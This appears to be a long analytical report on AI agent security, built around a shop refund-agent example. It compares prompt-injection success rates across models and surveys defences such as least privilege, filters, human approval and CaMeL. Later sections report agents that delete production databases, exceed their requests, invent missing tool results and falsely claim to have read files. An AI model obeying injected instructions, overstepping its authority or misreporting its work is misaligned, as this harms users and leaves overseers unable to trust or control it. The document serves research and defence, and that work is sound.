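| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same code and the same attacks, models ranged from failing every time to never failing. Results differed even between models from the same company, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5.2. Resistance also depended on the kind of attack. Nearly every direct attack worked on DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Coder, but the planted review, which is more like the refund email, did not.

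Results of zero successes in ten attempts are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the attempts had been independent, the true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They weren't independent, because the model could see its earlier replies. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 refused at length at first and in close to single words by the end, so some of its later refusals may have followed from the earlier ones.

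Oddly, the attack worked better on Llama under the stricter prompt. The researchers concluded that the extra rules had caused the rise, but they had also changed the planted review to get around those rules. The new wording could explain the rise just as well.

### What the providers report

Model providers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents released with a new model. The closest thing to a shared measure in these cards is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking models. Gray Swan selected about 1,800 attacks from those competitions that worked well across several models. It replays them in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks and estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Because the attacks are fixed, the benchmark does not test attackers who adapt.

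On this test, Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports 1.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 4.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The best result from another company in that comparison was 9.2 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. OpenAI reports 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

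These figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic's version had 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810. OpenAI's models ran with their safeguards on, while the Claude models had general misuse filters but not the extra protections against injection that Anthropic sells. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants had targeted in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. A gap between 8.5 and 9.2 per cent is therefore too small to be meaningful, though these differences probably can't explain one between 1 and 30 per cent.

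OpenAI's internal tests show a larger improvement than Gray Swan's benchmark. The share of indirect attacks that GPT-6 Astra resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. Failures therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of 18, compared with about three on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two factors needn't match, because the internal figure is an average for single attempts and the external one allows 15. But the internal tests also rely on GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI trains its models against, and a model is likely to do best against the kind of attacker it was trained on.

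Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November.

### When the attacker improves

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its system card includes tests with a more capable attacker, an automated one from Gray Swan called Shade. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained it on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones, so it had adapted to the tasks but not to the models under test. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, with longer training on the same scenarios and a wider variety of attacks.

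The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models had "thinking" on, meaning they reasoned in writing before acting, and none had Anthropic's injection-specific safeguards.

| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31 of 40) | 56.9% (38 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% (31 of 40) | 86.9% (40 of 40) |
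| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27 of 40) | 90.9% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.5% (36 of 40) |

The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent when the attacker improved, though the model and the scenarios stayed the same. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and can become badly out of date as attackers improve. The stronger test favoured the attacker, because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task they will attack. Anthropic regards it as a stress test rather than a forecast.

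The figures for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that one of Anthropic's filters flags as possible hacking. In the test with the original attacker, the older model answered 95 per cent of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks on it succeeded 9.77 per cent of the time, while none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and again followed none of the injections. The filter determined which requests each model answered, so the comparison may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is. Still, the filter, which is meant to prevent misuse, seems to have made injection easier. Customers who pay for Fable 5.1 are exposed to this weakness, and only Anthropic can change the routing.

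Anthropic's extra safeguards include probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. With probes on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.9 to 12.8 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Researchers outside the large providers have also tested models against attackers that adapt. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker tried to extract three secrets from a system prompt, revising its approach after each round of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all three secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all three, but its worst leak came only after 300 rounds.

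In this comparison, the models had no defences beyond their default settings. Each model also attacked itself, so Claude may have lasted longer because it was a better defender or because it was a worse attacker. The attacks were direct attempts to obtain secrets, and a model might respond differently to an instruction hidden in an email. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing and has an interest in the conclusion that models cannot protect themselves.

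However, other work supports the same conclusion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) reported that adaptive attackers had defeated published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

### One per cent, a hundred times

A low success rate may not protect anyone if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1 per cent per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Reducing the rate to 0.1 per cent lowers this to about 10 per cent, but an attacker can reach 63 per cent again by making about ten times as many attempts.

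The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but test results suggest otherwise. With an independent 9.3 per cent chance on each of its 200 attempts, the original Shade attacker would almost certainly have broken Fable 5.1 in all 40 scenarios, but it succeeded in only 31. Anthropic's browser tests allowed ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, using attacks first developed against an older Claude model. Against Fable 5.1, 2.64 per cent of attempts succeeded. The formula predicts that about 26 scenarios would have at least one success, but only ten did. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time, which should make success within 200 attempts nearly certain, but the actual success rate was 78.6 per cent. Attacks seem to succeed repeatedly in some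 scenarios and rarely in others, however often the attacker tries.

Learning has the opposite effect. When Deep and colleagues tested defences over hundreds of rounds, they typically saw a long period of near-zero scores and then a sudden breakthrough. A tester who stopped after 25 rounds would have recorded a low rate and wrongly projected it forward. This error is more serious for a deployer because it makes the system look safer than it is.

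The defender may also notice repeated attempts. A shop might block a customer whose emails keep setting off a detector. But an attacker can spread the emails across many shops. Anthropic points out that one message sent to a thousand inboxes threatens every agent that reads them, and each shop would see it only once.

Independence matters less to the total damage in that case. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who emails 1,000 shops will hijack ten agents on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the shops all use the same model in much the same way, the outcomes will tend to be correlated, with most messages hijacking no agents and an occasional one hijacking hundreds. This difference would matter a great deal to a provider that had agreed to cover its customers' losses.

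### Do the differences show that providers control the risk?

These experiments show that providers influence how often a model obeys an injected instruction, which is only one part of the risk. In the ticket-site tests, the application stayed the same while the number of successful direct attacks ranged from 0 to 40 out of 40, which would be hard to explain without that influence. The comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra also helps because it involves one provider and one benchmark. The success rate fell by more than two-thirds, so the halving assumed in the invented example is plausible. The system cards don't give a price for that kind of training, so it's unclear whether it costs the equivalent of $3 million.

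None of these comparisons isolates the effect of injection training. The models also differ in size, age and general ability, and a more capable model may be better at recognising a suspicious request for reasons unrelated to that training. This makes it harder to identify the best method, but it matters less for assigning responsibility, because the provider controls all of these factors.

Deployers also have some influence over the rate, because they choose the model and sometimes its settings. Anthropic's computer-use tests covered 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each by an attacker trained on those scenarios. Claude Opus 5 followed injections in 0.18 per cent of attempts with thinking on and 3.57 per cent with it off. A deployer that switched thinking off to save money would have faced about 20 times the risk in those tasks. Against the stronger coding attacker, however, the same model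 did slightly worse with thinking on, so the result doesn't apply to all kinds of work.

The application also matters, because a check on web addresses in the ticket site's code would have protected the site with all seven models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, like Thacker, place the vulnerability in the application. But the same site was in far more danger with Llama 3.3 than with GPT-5.2, and that difference can't come from the application.

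### Can any provider remove it?

No provider has shown that it can make a model reliably resist prompt injection, though in some tests no attacks succeeded. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in 110 browser scenarios. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 also resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. Seven months later, the stronger Shade attacker broke at least 36 of 40 coding scenarios against every newer Claude model in the test. The February result therefore didn't guarantee that coding agents in general would resist attacks, but the newer models weren't necessarily weaker, because the attackers and scenarios may have differed.

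Even if none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, again at the 95 per cent level. For the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, that limit is roughly 0.1 per cent, which is impressive but would still matter to a provider whose model reads millions of emails. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

These experiments can't prove that a complete fix is impossible, so David C's warning that one may never arrive remains a judgement about how language models work. A new design might separate instructions from data more firmly than segment embeddings have. Until one does, providers can lower the rate of successful attacks but can't promise to eliminate them. A published rate means little unless the report also describes the attack set, the number of attempts and how far the attacker could adapt.

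## Experiments on limiting what an injected model can do

No model provider can yet guarantee that its model will never follow instructions in a stranger's email, so application developers and deployers also try to limit the damage when it does. David C equates the worst case with giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. With the refund agent, a stranger could then look up any order and pay out any sum.

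### Taking privileges away

The oldest remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents at several levels: which tools are visible to the model, whether the current step needs a tool, what values the call may contain, how much data comes back, and how much authority one agent can pass to another. The shop could make the refund tool available only after a lookup has found a missing parcel, and allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order.

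An ordinary program does a known job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. The 2025 paper *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* explains that this is harder with a language model, which can do many different jobs. The paper finds that agents typically have access to all their tools, even those the current task doesn't require.

*PRISM* (2026) estimates which tools an agent needs by removing some and recording whether it still completes its tasks. This cut each role's permissions by 78.3 per cent and reduced the potential damage from an attack to 15.9 per cent of its level under full access. Agents completed 78.2 per cent of tasks. The shop might gain less, because its agent needs the refund tool, which is its most dangerous tool.

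The privilege-drop rule limits a model to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading, and it has to apply for as long as that text stays in the model's input. The refund agent must not get its refund tool back while a customer's email is still there, because the hidden note could still influence the next tool call.

The rule has few drawbacks when the agent does only what customers could do themselves. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a furniture shop's chatbot that files returns and cancels orders. Customers can already do both on the website, so the chatbot needs no extra authority once they have logged in.

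### Filters

An input filter inspects text before the agent reads it, and an output filter inspects the agent's reply or tool call. *PromptArmor* (2025) tested an input filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the material agents read contains planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 54.53 per cent of the time without a defence and never with GPT-4.1 as the filter.

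That result probably overstates the protection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed attacks often make defences look much stronger than they are. It also found that most defences either lose considerable usefulness or remain insecure.

Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks is a failure, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 per cent. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but a cheap filter could still stop many unsophisticated email attacks. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures can reveal it.

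### Human approval

People who are asked to approve each risky action approve too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

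Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful. Still, real users of the product approve 97 per cent of requests. Most are probably harmless, which makes it easy to stop reading them.

People can reject more unsafe actions when the approval screen gives them more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 actions each. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55 per cent of the unsafe actions. When the screen also showed the original instructions, the relevant history and a statement of what the action would do, they approved 24.2 per cent. The added information also raised the median decision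 time from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds and lowered approval of legitimate actions from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent.

Most of that improvement seems to come from simply having the facts, because a plain log of the same events reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5 per cent. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to stay alert. A shop assistant who sees one hijacked refund among hundreds of honest ones would probably do worse.

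Users can reduce the number of approval requests by setting rules in advance, but they may not set strict ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Some approved every action individually, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The agent then tried to take several actions that nobody had asked for. People with rules saw fewer approval requests, 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved most of the overreach when asked.

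Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which actions were approved automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Approval therefore probably works best when the software handles routine cases and leaves people only a few difficult ones.

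### How CaMeL fixes the plan

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is designed to protect the application even if hostile text fools a model. It uses two models and an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Suppose the shop tells its agent to read the next email and, if the courier has lost the parcel, refund the order to the original card. CaMeL might turn that request into this simplified program:

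```
email = read_next_email()
order_id = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
order = look_up_order(order_id)
if order.status == "lost" and not order.refunded:
    refund(order.total, order.original_card)
```

1. A privileged model receives the shop's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the program. It never sees the email, so the hidden note cannot persuade it to add a step.
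2. The interpreter runs the program, fetches the email and stores it under a name. The privileged model can use that name in its program without reading the contents.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number. The hidden note can make it return the wrong number but can't make it call the refund tool.
4. The interpreter records that the number came from the email, and that the order details depend on that number. It attaches this history to each value as a tag, called a capability, which can also record who may see the value.
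5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the values and their tags with the shop's security policy. It can then allow the call, block it or ask a person.

The £400 attack fails because the program takes the amount and destination from the order record and ignores the ones in the email.

The final check is necessary because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. Willison had earlier proposed the two-model arrangement without this tracking. CaMeL's designers pointed out that hostile text could make the quarantined model extract the wrong email address, and a legitimate step would then send a document to the attacker. In the refund program, the note could supply another customer's order number. To prevent this, somebody has to write a policy for CaMeL to enforce, requiring that the order belong to the person who sent the email.

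Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) argue in *The LLMbda Calculus* that systems of this kind often relax their guarantees to remain usable. They found that CaMeL's interpreter can treat a value as trusted even when the value depends on a condition that an attacker influenced.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports another gap, which appears when several agents work together. Although each agent used CaMeL correctly, one copied text from a database into its instructions to a second, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed private data to an attacker. A shop would face the same problem if one agent read the emails and wrote instructions for another that paid refunds. The researchers fixed it by sending untrusted values separately from instructions.

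### Fewer attacks, fewer completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models in teams of agents. They set no security policies, so the results measure only how well CaMeL protects the plan. On a version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. But on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

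Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write the program before seeing any data. If a lookup showed that the task needed another step, the program didn't include it. For example, a refund agent might find that only one of the two parcels in a customer's order was missing, but have no way to issue a partial refund.

The strongest models seemed to gain little security from CaMeL in exchange. Without it, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 only 1.5 per cent of the time and never against GPT-5.5. But these were fixed attacks, and Anthropic's coding tests showed that a stronger attacker can do far better. CaMeL's advantage is that more persuasive wording can't add a step to the plan.

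Defences that limit what an injected model can do tend to reduce performance more in less capable models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several such defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a company's own machines. With Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes permissions or a plan that other software enforces. CapLite, the researchers' own design, uses the simpler rule that details such as the recipient and amount must appear in the user's request.

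| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0.00% | 17,100 |

Some of the low attack rates reflect agents that did very little. With one model, CaMeL's programs failed to run 68 per cent of the time, and a program that doesn't run can't carry out an attack such as sending money. In the table, agents with the two most secure defences completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent.

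CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens as running without a defence, and customers usually pay by the token. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a similar increase with GPT-4o, with the median task using 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. A delay hardly matters when processing a batch of emails overnight, but it would annoy a customer in a live chat.

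The lost work may matter more than the tokens. If an agent does work worth $10,000 a year, losing 13.4 per cent of it costs $1,340, which is more than the $1,000 allowed for restrictions in the cost-sharing example.

### Six ways to build a narrower agent

CaMeL is an example of one of the six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Each pattern gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

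| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Requests the developer did not anticipate |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside material | Changing the plan in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents and simple answers |
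| Dual LLM | One model plans without reading untrusted text, while another reads it without tools | Planning that depends on the meaning of the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Steps the program did not foresee |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Answers that respond to details in the message |

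The patterns also differ in what they protect. If an assistant plans to email today's schedule to the user's boss, a hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the email says. Context minimisation addresses attacks like that of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The software turns the request into a database search and deletes the customer's wording before the model presents the result.

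Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns. For their furniture chatbot, they suggest an action selector with context minimisation. A shop that wants an agent only for orders and returns can follow that advice, but a company selling a universal assistant would have to give up much of what it advertises.

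### Which refunds survive

A strict privilege-drop rule would leave every payment to staff. CapLite would have much the same effect if the shop told its agent to "deal with today's refund emails", because that request names no customer or amount. The agent would need confirmation for each refund, and whoever confirmed them would soon experience the fatigue that Anthropic measured.

A program like the one above, combined with a £100 limit, would let a refund go through automatically only if the order belongs to the sender, the shop has not already refunded it, the courier's record shows the parcel as lost, and the money goes back to the original card.

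Refunds to an account named in an email become impossible. *LedgerAgent* (2026) enforces a similar rule in a simulated shop, where refunds can go only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a customer asks for the money on another card, the software rejects the tool call, the agent explains the rule, and the customer accepts a refund to the gift card.

A written instruction is less reliable than a check enforced in code. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a customer tried to divert a refund to a different payment method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other leading models broke the shop's rule even though their system prompt stated it. With a coded check, the agent refused the refund and passed the case to a person.

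The shop would still need human approval for refunds above £100, for customers who have closed the original card, and for cases that depend on judgement, such as when a customer says a vase arrived broken and the shop has no record to confirm or refute it. If a model decided such a case from the email, hostile text could influence the decision without changing the plan.

Some false claims are easier to check because records contradict them. In an example from *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), an attacker injects text claiming that an earlier refund never arrived, and the agent prepares to pay $3,612.59 again. A check blocks the payment because the payment record shows that the shop has already refunded the order. Two legitimate refunds in the same session go through.

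### When the hostile text changes a summary

A stranger's email can also do harm without causing a tool call. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a test in which a support worker asks an agent for a short update on a ticket. In a comment on the ticket, the customer claims that staff have already agreed to a full refund and a discount. If the update repeats the claim as fact, a worker may approve the refund in good faith.

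Neither a limit on the refund tool nor CaMeL's fixed plan would correct the summary, because the quarantined model still reads the hostile text and writes text as its output. Xu and colleagues likewise state that CapLite's guarantee does not cover attacks that aim only to put a sentence in the agent's final answer.

This weakens human approval too, because the reviewer may rely on the same summary. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by having trusted software record events independently of the agent's account. The shop could also show the reviewer the payment record and any staff approvals, taken directly from its systems. That would expose the customer's false claim, but it wouldn't help when the answer isn't in any record, which is also why Thacker's security-log example is difficult.

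### Can deployers handle the problem?

A deployer that builds its own agent can do a lot without access to the model's weights, such as limiting refunds, checking destinations and using an interpreter like CaMeL's. However, CaMeL tends to reduce usefulness more with less capable models, so a deployer that can afford only a weaker model loses more usefulness for the same protection.

Some useful safeguards come only from the model provider. Anthropic runs its probes on its own side of the API, so a customer can buy or build another detector but can't use Anthropic's probes with a rival's model.

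Providers also build safeguards around the model. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 indirect attacks ten times each on coding agents. Attacks on agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83 per cent when OpenAI's automatic review checked its actions. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference supports the view that the application layer matters. But OpenAI made both the model and the review software, so the result is weak evidence that an independent deployer could do as well.

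Small deployers may struggle to write the necessary rules. *SPA* (2026) notes that detailed policies protect an agent only if someone has written a correct and complete policy for each tool. Willison still finds such policies difficult after two decades in application security. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, isolating the agent from the rest of a computer system also takes continuing work, because each new capability needs configuring. A shop with no programmer could set a £100 limit if the product offered that setting, but could hardly maintain a policy for every tool.

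CapLite offers a partial answer because it derives its policy automatically from the tools' descriptions. A platform provider or application developer could build something similar once and supply it to thousands of customers. This would probably be cheaper than having each customer write its own policy, but the low completion rate in the tests suggests that many customers would switch it off.

A customer that buys a closed product can't put an interpreter between the model and its tools, so it can use only the controls that the vendor provides. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated check the default for new coding sessions on several plans. Administrators could choose another default or turn the check off, but Anthropic decided which settings were available.

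The shop could still refuse to connect its refund system, or ask its payment service to cap refunds. Even those measures may be unavailable if the assistant operates a screen. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that many fine-grained controls require tools with clearly defined meanings, which agents that use a browser or computer often lack. A rule can easily block a tool named "refund", but a mouse click might approve a refund or close a window. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model, but a shop can follow that advice only if the vendor tells it how large the risk is.

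## Harmful actions that no attacker caused

Models can take harmful actions on ordinary requests, so a shop could keep every hostile email away from its refund agent and still lose money because of what the agent does. In such cases, there is no attacker to share the blame and no planted text for a filter to catch. These failures take several forms, and different checks would catch them.

| Failure | Example in the shop | A check that could catch it |
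|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool or argument | The agent refunds £500 on a £50 order | Comparing the amount with the order |
| Action beyond the request | Asked to refund one order, the agent also cancels the customer's other orders | Withholding the cancellation tool |
| Action based on an invented fact | The courier lookup returns nothing, and the agent pays as if the parcel were lost | Reading the courier's record in code |
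| False report | The agent tells the customer that a refund has gone through when it never called the tool | Comparing the message with the payment log |

A wrong argument can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it, according to a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only part of the data. Some failures fit two rows of the table. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes an agent that changes the login policy for a whole system when it meant to configure one user, which is both a wrong setting and more than anyone asked for.

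### Doing more than the user asked

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks that offered a chance to overstep. In one, a user asked the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk, and another was the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four agent products deleted the passwords.

The researchers ran 500 such scenarios on four frameworks. A framework is the software that gives a model its tools, standing instructions and rules about when to ask the user, so it belongs to the application layer. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, later tested the same frameworks in a different way. Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the table shows how often it overstepped.

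| Framework | Fixed scenarios | Scenarios chosen to provoke overreach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |

In both studies, the same model behaved very differently when the framework changed. Across the second study's 20 combinations of framework and model, the framework accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the rate, the model for 21 per cent, and the particular pairing for 23 per cent.

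OpenHands ranked as the safest framework in the first study and the most dangerous in the second, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to which framework to buy. The second study steered its runs towards scenarios that had already triggered overreach and added text that nudged agents to overstep, so its overall overreach rate of 19.5 per cent is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use. It also counted any unexpected new or missing file as a violation, and many of those may be trivial. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents left unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79 per cent of runs on system tasks.

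Instructions also affect how often agents overreach, though it's unclear how much. In 76 paired scenarios, Qu, Zhang and colleagues removed a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Overreach in Claude Code rose by 12 to 17 percentage points with each of three models. When they also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect for one model shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6.

For attacks, the model may matter more than the framework. *ActBench* (2026) found attack success rates of 10.1 to 94.4 per cent across models in one framework, but 73.7 to 94.4 per cent across agents that used the same model. The second range may be narrower because that model was so easy to attack that no framework could help it much.

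An agent can avoid overreach by asking before it acts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared what ten models recommended when shown a proposed action with what they did when given the same task and a set of tools. Every model asked less often than it recommended asking. For one, the rate fell from 47.5 per cent when recommending to 4.2 per cent when acting. A developer who tests a model by asking what it would do will therefore overestimate its caution.

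The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy settled the answer, each scoring at least 97.3 per cent. Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, a set of tasks based on 44 real cases. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection.

### Inventing what a tool did not return

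An agent may also guess when it lacks information. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for facts they could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool returned nothing usable. With a typical developer's prompt, 14.1 per cent of the answers from their main model, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, were what the researchers call dishonest. These included invented values, unusable values passed on as the answer, and false excuses for not answering.

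The rate of dishonest answers depended mostly on what the tool returned. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3 per cent were when it reported success and blanked out the value. Some of those answers may have just given the balance as "[REDACTED]", which would mislead few people. An empty result, which is closer to the shop's missing courier record, led to a dishonest answer 8.1 per cent of the time.

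The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. The overall rate fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. Adding a sentence takes almost no effort, so the application developer looks like the cheapest cost avoider for this failure. But few developers may know to add it. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. The makers of those frameworks could add the sentence once for all the developers who use them.

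### Reporting work that never happened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and checked the tool records to see which files the agents had opened. They tested 12 models, eight of them in their vendors' own command-line tools. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread.

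Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4 per cent were misleading. In most of these, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in the rest it did not mention the gap. The share of misleading reviews ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers designed the tasks to require long and thorough reading, so the rates would probably be lower on simple jobs. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4 per cent.

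Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards work that looks finished, although they did not test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and said it had reduced them by rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do a task. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Requiring six of the models to delegate parts of the review to helper agents did not solve the problem either. More runs covered every file, but 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, still did not disclose that they were incomplete.

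A developer can catch many false reports without changing the model, because the evidence is in the tool records. The shop's software could wait for the payment service to confirm the refund before sending the message "your refund has gone through." Asking a second model to check the first is less reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that models used as judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

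### Three incidents

Replit sells a platform where customers build software with an AI agent. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts and had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, which is poor evidence of the cause because a model's account of its own failure is more generated text.

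*Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, explains that Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and used a database there. Replit therefore supplied the agent, the database and the connection between them. Apparently nothing technical enforced Lemkin's order to freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and did not blame Lemkin in the posts that Fortune quoted. Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan, none of which requires the model to behave better.

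The coding company Cursor had a smaller incident in April 2025, while using a model to answer support emails. Customers puzzled at being logged out when they switched devices got a reply signed "Sam" about a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as limiting each subscription to one device "as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy. Fortune reported that some users said they were cancelling, and co-founder Michael Truell corrected the answer on Reddit.

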